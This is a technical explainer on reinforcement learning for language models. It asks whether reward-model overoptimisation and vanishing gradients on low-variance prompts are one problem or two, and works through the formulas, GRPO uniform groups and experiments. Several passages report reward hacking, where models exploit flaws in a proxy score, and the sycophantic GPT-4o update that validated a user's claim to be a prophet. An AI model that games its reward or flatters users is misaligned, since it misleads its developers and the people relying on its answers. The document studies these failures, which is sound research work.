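# Reward-model overoptimisation and the failure to train on low-variance prompts: one optimisation problem or two?

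## Training a language model against a reward

Reward-model overoptimisation and vanishing gradients on low-variance prompts are two ways in which reinforcement learning goes wrong for language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer is scored with a number, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Overoptimisation happens because the score is an imperfect measure of what people want. Past some point, further training raises the score while the answers get worse. Vanishing gradients occur on prompts where almost every answer the model is likely to write earns the same score. The scores then give no direction in which to adjust the model, so it hardly changes. Both problems arise from the same few parts of the training method, which makes it hard to say whether they are fundamentally one problem.

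### Policies, prompts and rewards

A prompt is the text a model receives, such as a question, and an output is the complete text it writes in reply. The model has no single fixed reply. It gives every possible output a probability and draws one at random. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy, and write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that output, the expected reward on the prompt is the average over outputs, each weighted by its probability:

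$$V(x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Suppose a policy solves a certain algebra problem one time in four, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward $V$ on that prompt is 0.25. Training aims to raise the average of $V$ over a large set of prompts. Each prompt is usually a separate one-move game in which the policy produces one output and receives one reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains.

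The reward is easy to define for algebra but not for most of what people ask of a chatbot, so developers use human comparisons of answers instead. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the outputs of many models, in which the prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer. Such judgements are much easier to collect than example answers written by hand, but they are ambiguous. In this case, the label does not show whether the second answer won for its correct name, its careful tone, or both.

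A reward model turns many such comparisons into a score for any output. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares the survey's title, gives the usual recipe. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that converts its internal state into a single number, and train it so that the chosen output in each pair scores above the rejected one. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

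$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs. Since the formula uses only gaps, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other outputs to the same prompt. The standard measure of how far apart these scores lie is the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward across the outputs a policy gives to one prompt.

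A reward can come from a rule instead of a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes both. For some maths problems, the language model must put its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. Creative writing has no such check, so a learned reward model scores it.

DeepSeek-AI later limited its use of learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used none in its maths, coding and logic training because the company had found them open to reward hacking, in which the language model earns a high reward by exploiting the reward model's flaws. The company did train a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs, and another for safety on 106,000 labelled examples. But it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its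 final training stage, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

The true reward is the quality that training is meant to raise, and the proxy reward is the score that training actually uses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that rule-based rewards are usually proxies, as reward models are, because a maths checker typically ignores the intermediate steps and can misread the answer, and a set of unit tests is never complete. A checker is often a better proxy than a reward model.

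### From scores to a changed policy

Given a reward, most developers change the policy with some version of policy gradient. The model samples outputs and receives their rewards. The algorithm then shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that outputs with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less so. In one formula:

$$\nabla_\theta V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(x,y)=r(x,y)-V(x)$$

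The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes output $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is the output's reward minus the average for that prompt, and it sets the sign and size of the update along that direction. Lambert notes that subtracting the average does not change the expected gradient. Probabilities must sum to one, so giving every output's term the same weight adds nothing in expectation. The subtraction only makes estimates from a few samples less noisy.

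The same cancellation causes the trouble with low-variance prompts. If all the probable outputs earn nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero, and so is the gradient. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) gives a precise bound for this effect.

Nothing in the formula keeps the policy near its starting point. Developers usually add a penalty for that, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and maximise

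$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is measured in nats, and 1 nat means, roughly, that a typical output of the trained policy is 2.7 times as probable as under the reference.

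Liu and colleagues give an exact solution to the penalised problem. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds relative to another output by about 22,000. If every output earns the same reward, the factor cancels and the best policy is the reference policy.

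*DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls the KL penalty the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model, and sets its coefficient at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* later lowered the coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to a fixed starting point. According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty. They may still clip each update, as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does, but clipping restrains only a single step and does not limit how far the policy drifts over thousands of steps.

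A developer can also use a reward without training the policy. In best-of-n, the developer samples $n$ outputs, scores them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger $n$ raises the chance of finding a good output but also, as Liu and colleagues warn, of finding one that exploits an error in the reward model. If all $n$ outputs tie, the choice among them is arbitrary and the method gains nothing.

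*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has become particularly popular for reasoning tasks. PPO estimates the average reward with a second network, often about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

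If only the first of four sampled outputs for the algebra problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The squares of these four differences add up to 0.75 and average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. (Software that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four gets 1.5 and −0.5.) The update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

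Rewards of 0.01, 0, 0, 0 would produce the same advantages, because the division removes the scale of the differences. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is every advantage, because software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. A group in which all outputs fail or all succeed is called a uniform group.

### The two failures

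Uniform groups are common. At a success rate of 25%, a group of four outputs contains no successes 32% of the time. Larger groups help, but hard prompts offset the gain. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that at a success rate of 10%, a group of 16 still contains no successes 18.5% of the time.

The problem is worse in logs from real training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with eight outputs per group. Of the 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups whose outputs all received the same reward, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. On those steps, only the KL term acted on the policy.

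That count needs some care because eight right answers are as uniform as eight wrong ones. A vanishing gradient is a failure only where the expected reward is far below its maximum, since the policy has little left to learn from a problem it already solves every time. But the two cases can look the same on a reward curve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, reports a maths run in which 70% of steps carried no gradient. The policy had come to answer easy problems correctly on every attempt and still failed hard ones on every attempt, and the reward curve flattened just as it would have if the policy had reached its ceiling.

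The best-known public example of overoptimisation is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the textbook that the training included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the primary rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and trial users preferred the new model, but it validated nearly anything people told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI shipped the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

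This is more an illustration than a measurement, because nobody tracked the true reward during that run. In controlled experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tracked a stand-in for the true reward and found that it peaked and then fell while the proxy reward climbed.

Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy can score well on new prompts too, as Lambert stresses, but the score measures the wrong thing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, best known in a later paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

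### What "the same problem" could mean

The policy moves too little on low-variance prompts and too far under reward-model overoptimisation. These opposite failures could still count as one problem, as a hydrologist could argue of drought and flood, depending on what "one problem" means. The phrase has at least four meanings here.

1. **One equation describes both.** A single formula for how the policy changes would give a near-standstill for some values and a fall in true reward for others. This is the easiest claim to establish and the least informative. The same water balance, inflow minus outflow, covers a drought and a flood.
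2. **One cause produces both.** Some single defect, in the reward or the data or the algorithm, would have to lie behind both failures, so that a training run without it would suffer neither.
3. **One remedy cures both.** This is a practical matter: change one thing and see whether both failures shrink. A reservoir helps against drought and flood even though too little rain causes one and too much the other.
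4. **One turns into the other.** Two distinct failures can still be linked in time. Parched ground sheds heavy rain, so a drought can make the next flood worse. Likewise, a step that gets a stalled policy moving might push it into overoptimisation.

One of these claims can be true and the next false. The claims about remedies and conversion probably matter most to someone running a training job, because they bear on what to change and what to watch afterwards.

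The literature only partly answers whether reward-model overoptimisation and the failure to train on low-variance prompts are one problem or two, and has not settled the question. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the two failures to different properties of a reward model. Low accuracy, meaning that the model often ranks pairs of outputs wrongly, makes reward hacking more likely. Low reward variance leaves training with almost no gradient to follow, even if every ranking is correct. This suggests that the two failures are separate problems, at least in their causes.

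Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can concentrate its probability on a mediocre output and stall there for an arbitrarily long time. They also prove that a proxy which wrongly gives this output a low reward can speed up the rise in true reward. Errors in the reward make overoptimisation possible, but they can also sometimes prevent a stall. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, though experiments with real language models suggest the same effect.

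Both papers address what makes a reward useful for training, not whether there is one optimisation problem or two. Much of the case for either view is therefore inferred from results that researchers published for other purposes.

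## Why prompts with uniform rewards barely train

A prompt whose likely outputs all get the same reward produces no gradient, but exact ties are an extreme case. A learned reward model gives nearly every output a slightly different score, and a policy that fails a maths problem 999 times in 1,000 still solves it once. Whether training slows on such prompts or stops for practical purposes depends on how fast the gradient shrinks as the rewards become more similar. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* answered this with a general theorem in 2023 and tested its consequences on small models.

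### A ceiling on the gradient

For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem is

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma\;\Big(\mathrm{std}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{2/3}$$

The left-hand side is the length of the gradient, which measures how strongly one prompt pushes the model's parameters to change. $L$ is the length of the output in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them into probabilities. $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. A small change to the parameters can change the logits at any position by at most about $\gamma$ times the size of that change. Formally, $\gamma$ is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the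 parameters) over all positions and all possible beginnings of an output.

Neither $L$ nor $\gamma$ depends on the reward, so for a given model and output length, cutting the reward's standard deviation by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound by a factor of 100. The bound does not include the expected reward, so the gradient vanishes whether a prompt's outputs all fail or all succeed. Nor does it include the true reward, unless training uses it. If the proxy reward gives two outputs the same score, the policy cannot learn to prefer one of them, however much they differ in true quality.

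The proof splits the outputs into two sets, according to whether their reward is within a threshold $c$ of the average. Outputs with rewards further from the average may each affect the gradient strongly, but they are rare. By Chebyshev's inequality, their total probability is at most $\mathrm{std}^2/c^2$, which limits their contribution to $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{std}^2/c^2$. For the other outputs, the proof uses the softmax. The gradient with respect to a token's logit equals the token's probability multiplied by the change in expected reward from choosing that token. When all the rewards are within $c$ of the average, that change is at most $2c$. Since the token probabilities sum to one, the logit gradients at one position add up to at most $2c$ in absolute value, and the whole set contributes at most $2L\gamma c$. Setting $c=\mathrm{std}^{2/3}$ makes both contributions proportional to $\mathrm{std}^{2/3}$,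 and their coefficients, 4 and 2, add up to the 6 in the theorem.

A shorter argument gives a stronger result. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a paper on training language models for social interaction, assumes that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ has length at most a constant $G$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the gradient to $G$ times the reward's standard deviation. The 2023 proof already shows that each token adds at most $2\gamma$ to that length, so $G$ can be $2L\gamma$. The resulting bound, $2L\gamma\,\mathrm{std}$, is lower than the original for every possible standard deviation above zero. The two-thirds power is therefore a by-product of the original proof.

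Both results are ceilings. A small standard deviation guarantees a small gradient, but a large one does not guarantee a large gradient.

PPO has the same problem. Its gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each iteration, and stays close to it during the iteration as long as the policy has changed little.

Adam, the standard optimiser for this kind of training, usually doesn't help prompts with tiny gradients. It rescales gradients so that small ones still produce steps of a normal size, but only after adding up the gradients of all the prompts in a batch. If one prompt contributes 1 to the gradient of some parameter and another contributes 0.001, Adam multiplies both by the same factor, so the first still counts for 1,000 times as much as the second. Adam could help if every prompt in the batch had a tiny gradient, but batches usually mix prompts of many difficulties.

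### Prompts with two or three possible outputs

The simplest example, a prompt with two possible outputs, shows how severe the slowdown can be. The good output earns 1, the bad one earns 0, and the policy gives the good one probability $p$. The expected reward is then $p$, and the reward variance is $p(1-p)$. Each output has its own logit, and training follows gradient flow, an idealisation in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient.

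The gradient raises the good output's logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$ and lowers the bad one's at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at $2p(1-p)$. The softmax turns a change in this gap into a change in $p$ that is smaller by another factor of $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2$$

A rare good output thus suffers twice. It has little weight in the gradient, and a given change in its logit adds little to its probability. Solving the equation gives the time that the policy takes to reach even odds from a starting probability $p_0$:

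$$T(p_0)=\frac12\left[\frac1{p_0}-\frac1{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

This comes to 6.6 units of time from $p_0=0.1$, 54 from 0.01, and 506 from 0.001. The policy spends about half of those 506 units getting from 0.001 to 0.002. For small $p_0$ the time is roughly $1/(2p_0)$, so training takes about ten times as long for each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, shows the model the right output and trains it to raise that output's probability, $p$. Its loss, $-\ln p$, widens the gap between the logits at a rate of $2(1-p)$, which is fastest when $p$ is small. Reaching even odds takes 2.8 units of time from $p = 0.01$ and 4.0 from $p = 0.001$. These times follow from exact solutions in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, after rescaling its rewards from ±1 to 0 and 1. For linear models with any number of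 labels, the paper proves that reinforcement learning needs a time at least proportional to $1/\mathrm{std}^2$, while supervised fine-tuning needs at most a multiple of $\ln(1/\mathrm{std})$.

The theorem's upper bound is also loose in this example. With $L=\gamma=1$ and $p=0.001$, the bound on the gradient's length is 0.6, but the actual length is 0.0014.

With a third possible output, training can also stall because the policy moves towards a suboptimal output. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compared two starting policies that each gave 94% of their probability to the same suboptimal output. When the best output started at 5% and the remaining one at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. With those two shares swapped, the policy drifted towards a suboptimal output and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. The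 policy was improving as it drifted, but once it gave nearly all its probability to one output, the reward variance was close to zero again.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call such a policy a corner and explain why it gets stuck. When the policy samples an output worse than its average, the update lowers that output's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Nearly all of the increase goes to the output that already dominates, so the best output can at first become less likely relative to it. Shang and colleagues proved that this stall on a mediocre output can last arbitrarily long.

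Researchers knew before 2023 that the gradient vanishes near corners, where a policy gives almost all its probability to a single output. Language models rarely do this, so the theorem matters because it also covers policies that spread their probability over many outputs. If a policy gives many differently worded wrong answers to a prompt and they all earn the same reward, it gets as little gradient as if it had repeated one of them every time.

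### The 2023 experiments

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* tested whether the effect matters in practice, using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, and GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. The reward was a measure of overlap with reference texts for six of the datasets and a learned sentiment classifier's score for the seventh, IMDB. The researchers trained the models with PPO and, for comparison, with supervised fine-tuning.

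Many prompts in three datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen) had a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. NarrativeQA, for example, gives the model a passage and a question. The pretrained model tended to continue the passage instead of answering, so its likely outputs were all about equally bad.

For each dataset, the researchers measured the correlation between a prompt's reward standard deviation before training and how much its average reward changed during training. If low variance holds reinforcement learning back, this correlation should be higher for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning.

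| Dataset | Task | Correlation, RL | Correlation, supervised | Reward before | After RL | After supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Answer questions on a text | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | Describe a table | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | Write a sentence from given words | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 | Translate | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
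| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise news | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DailyDialog | Continue a conversation | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | Continue a film review positively | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

The correlation was higher for reinforcement learning on every dataset except IMDB, where most low-variance prompts already had a high reward and neither method could raise it much. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning did not improve the reward, while supervised fine-tuning more than quadrupled it. Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on translation, dialogue and film reviews, so it is not the weaker method in general. The evidence is weaker for CommonGen, one of the three affected datasets, where the correlation for reinforcement learning was only 0.18.

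These are also only correlations, and poor exploration could explain them. A language model has a vast number of possible outputs and cannot learn from a good one it never samples. The researchers therefore ruled out poor exploration by using classification tasks, where each label counts as an output, and computing the exact gradient from the reward of every label. The tasks were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and the similarity of sentence pairs (STS-B), each with a different kind of neural network.

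They first trained each network to spread its probability evenly over several labels for each example. They then chose one label as correct and gave it a reward of 1 and every other label −1. For 10% of the examples, the network had learned to assign a low probability to the correct label, so almost all its probable outputs earned −1.

Over 5,000 passes through the data, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples but easily reached one on the others. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum on both. The result was the same when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a low starting reward was not the cause. Poor exploration therefore cannot be the only reason for the stall, although it may well worsen it in real language tasks. Errors in the reward cannot be the only reason either, because the reward in these tests was exactly right.

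The usual adjustments did not help. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning with default settings reached a training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 gave 0.053 at best. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, gave 0.077 at best. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely, gave 0.080 at best. A higher learning rate scales every prompt's gradient by the same factor, so it has the same weakness as Adam. Temperature and entropy bonuses can produce a gradient where there was none, but with so many possible outputs, that gradient is unlikely to point towards the good ones.

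Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked much better and raised the NarrativeQA reward to 0.537, but it requires someone to write example answers. If its main benefit is to make good outputs likely enough to give reinforcement learning a usable gradient, a little of it should be enough. A test of this used 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual training steps. Reinforcement learning from that starting point reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. Before reinforcement learning, the model was noticeably worse after the short phase than after the full one, so reinforcement learning closed almost all of the gap. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that low reward variance was the obstacle on NarrativeQA.

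The models were small even for 2023, and none of the rewards came from a model of human preferences. So the paper is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common the problem is in current training.

### Low variance and uniform groups

The theorem concerns the variance over everything the policy might write. An algorithm such as GRPO sees only a small group of outputs, and these can all earn the same reward even if the policy's outputs as a whole do not. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $g$ independent outputs is uniform with probability

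$$P(\text{uniform})=p^g+(1-p)^g$$

The first term is the chance that all the outputs succeed and the second that all of them fail. With groups of eight, a common size, the formula gives:

| Success rate $p$ | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | ~0% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% | ~0% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% | ~0% | 43.0% |
| 25% | 10.0% | ~0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
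| 90% | ~0% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| 99% | ~0% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

With groups of eight, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time gets uniform rewards in two-thirds of its groups. Its exact gradient is still far from zero, and in the two-output example it would reach a 50% success rate in about 12 units of time. The mixed groups make up for the uniform ones. An identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) implies that if an algorithm subtracts the group average and does not divide by the standard deviation, its average update for groups of size $g$ is $(g-1)/g$ times the true gradient. For groups of eight that is seven-eighths, whatever the success rate. Uniform groups therefore waste computation and make training noisier, but they do not stop it.

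Sampling larger groups makes uniform rewards less likely, but it doesn't help if the reward variance over the whole distribution is tiny, because the true gradient is then close to zero. Both problems occur at very low success rates. A policy that solves a problem once in a million attempts has almost no gradient, and it will probably never sample the success needed to estimate it.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups are uniform when the success rate is below 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, which helps little if the policy's success rate is far below it.

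Their experiments also show that too much supervised fine-tuning before GRPO can hurt later training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, for between 1 and 5.8 passes over a set of worked solutions, then trained each version with GRPO. More fine-tuning raised the initial success rate on a single attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%. But the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts peaked during GRPO at 80.6% for the most lightly tuned version and 48.1% for the most heavily tuned one. In one run, the heavily tuned version's success rate on a single attempt fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, the formula predicts that 85% of groups are uniform. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started between 35% and 41%, far above the threshold, and showed no such decline.

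Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to a cycle in which similar outputs produce groups with uniform rewards, which in turn stop the model from learning. This better explains why the heavily tuned model struggled to recover than why it got worse. A policy with no gradient should not change, but this one lost three-quarters of its success rate in 150 steps.

### How common uniform groups are

Bay and Yearick estimated how often groups would be uniform using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each, measured over 64 attempts. Groups of four would be uniform 59% of the time, groups of eight 44% and groups of 64 still 17%. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded every time on 7.2%. Some of the problems it never solved are hard rather than impossible, since a model with a 1% chance of solving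 a problem fails 64 times in a row more often than not. Bay and Yearick's conclusion that the combined 11.2% would yield no gradient at any group size is therefore too strong.

Actual training runs give similar or higher figures. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models using ordinary GRPO with groups of eight. On maths, 54% of groups were uniform for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 47% for the 4-billion-parameter one. On logic puzzles, the shares were 63% and 57%. The 58.77% of steps with uniform groups that *EP-GRPO* reported on MATH is in the same range.

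Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of prompts produced any variation in reward (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*). They had already filtered one of their two datasets to remove prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model. Filtering once before training is evidently not enough, because a prompt's difficulty changes as the policy learns.

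The uniform share also tends to grow during training. It grew in the *EP-GRPO* run, and the paper concludes that the model does not naturally outgrow the problem. But the share can also grow because the policy is improving. As it masters more prompts, their groups become uniform because every output is right. Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 artificial prompts whose starting difficulties matched Big-Math, and the uniform share rose towards 100% as the simulated policy solved nearly everything. The *EP-GRPO* figures count all-correct and all-wrong groups together, so they are compatible with either explanation.

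### Failed prompts and solved prompts

*What Broke & Why* advises developers to log the share of uniform groups from the first step. Logging all-wrong and all-correct groups separately would be more informative, because only all-wrong groups clearly mark prompts the policy still has something to learn on.

Solved prompts usually stay solved, so sampling new outputs for them is largely wasteful. For most of training in the tool-calling experiments, if all of a prompt's outputs were correct in one pass through the data, all of its new outputs were correct in the next pass more than 80% of the time for single-turn tasks and more than 90% of the time for multi-turn tasks.

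Failed prompts are harder to predict because some later become solvable. Ellison and colleagues compare two hypothetical prompts. The first improves from a 5% success rate to 20%, which lowers the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same reward from 66% to 17%. The second improves from 55% to 92%, which raises that chance from 1% to 51%. The second prompt gains more in accuracy, but the first becomes far more useful for further training.

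To predict which prompts would open up in this way, Ellison and colleagues gave a model a short trial run on 512 prompts and compared its success rate before and after on every prompt in the full set, which for maths contained 17,398 problems. They tested the predictions on the third of the maths prompts with the lowest initial success rates, split into two halves with the same average success rate, one predicted to open up and the other not. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 40.1% accuracy on standard maths tests after training on the promising half and 32.8% after training on the other. In the promising half, 47.1% of groups were mixed, compared with 28.6% in the other.

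The theorem bounds only the gradient that a prompt itself produces. All prompts share the same model parameters, so training on some prompts can improve the policy on others. The trial run covered only about 3% of the maths problems, yet it helped to predict which of the rest would become learnable. The policy may therefore still improve on a prompt with a vanishing gradient, provided that enough other relevant prompts still have gradients.

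All-correct groups can also hide differences in quality, because "correct" means only that the outputs earned the full proxy reward. If a maths checker checks only the final answer, eight outputs can all earn 1 even though some use sound reasoning and others reach the right number through errors that cancel out. The proxy reward then has zero variance while the true reward still varies, so the policy gets no gradient towards the sounder outputs.

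## How optimising a reward model lowers true reward

A policy learns nothing from a prompt whose likely outputs all receive the same proxy reward. Where the proxy rewards differ, it learns to produce the higher-scoring outputs more often, whether or not they are better. At first they usually are better, so true reward rises too. Overoptimisation begins when further optimisation still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

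### What counts as overoptimisation

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the condition for a single step of training. If $\hat J(\pi)$ is a policy's expected proxy reward and $J(\pi)$ its expected true reward, the step from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$ overoptimises when

$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1})>\hat J(\pi_t)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1})<J(\pi_t)$$

Diminishing returns do not meet this condition. A step that adds 1 point of proxy reward and only 0.1 of true reward is inefficient but harmless. A large gap between the two rewards does not meet it either. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It overrates every output but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n never does worse with a larger $n$.

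Some reward hacking also falls outside the definition. Wahi describes a prompt edit that raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations now used vocabulary that the judging model scored higher. The model's precision at finding defects did not change, so the higher score was spurious, but true reward did not fall.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) does produce a fall. A prompt has three possible outputs with true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 60% true reward and 40% an irrelevant feature that the third output has in abundance, which gives proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose that the reference policy gives the third output a probability of only 1% and splits the rest evenly. Applying the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, with penalty strength $\beta$,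 gives:

| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| $\beta=0.03$ | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| $\beta=0.005$ | 48% | ~0% | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| $\beta=0.002$ | ~0% | ~0% | ~100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The proxy correctly ranks the first output above the second, and these are the two that the reference policy usually writes, so mild optimisation raises true reward. The third output's proxy reward is only 0.02 higher than the first's, so the policy shifts to the third only when the penalty is very weak. True reward then falls far below its starting value.

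If the third output had scored 0.61, even unlimited optimisation would have ended at the best output. But the error could still have slowed training by causing the kind of stall Shang and colleagues describe.

### The 2022 experiments

To observe true reward falling in a real model, researchers need to measure it at many stages of optimisation, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either best-of-n or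 PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

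The fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain there is $\beta$ times that distance.

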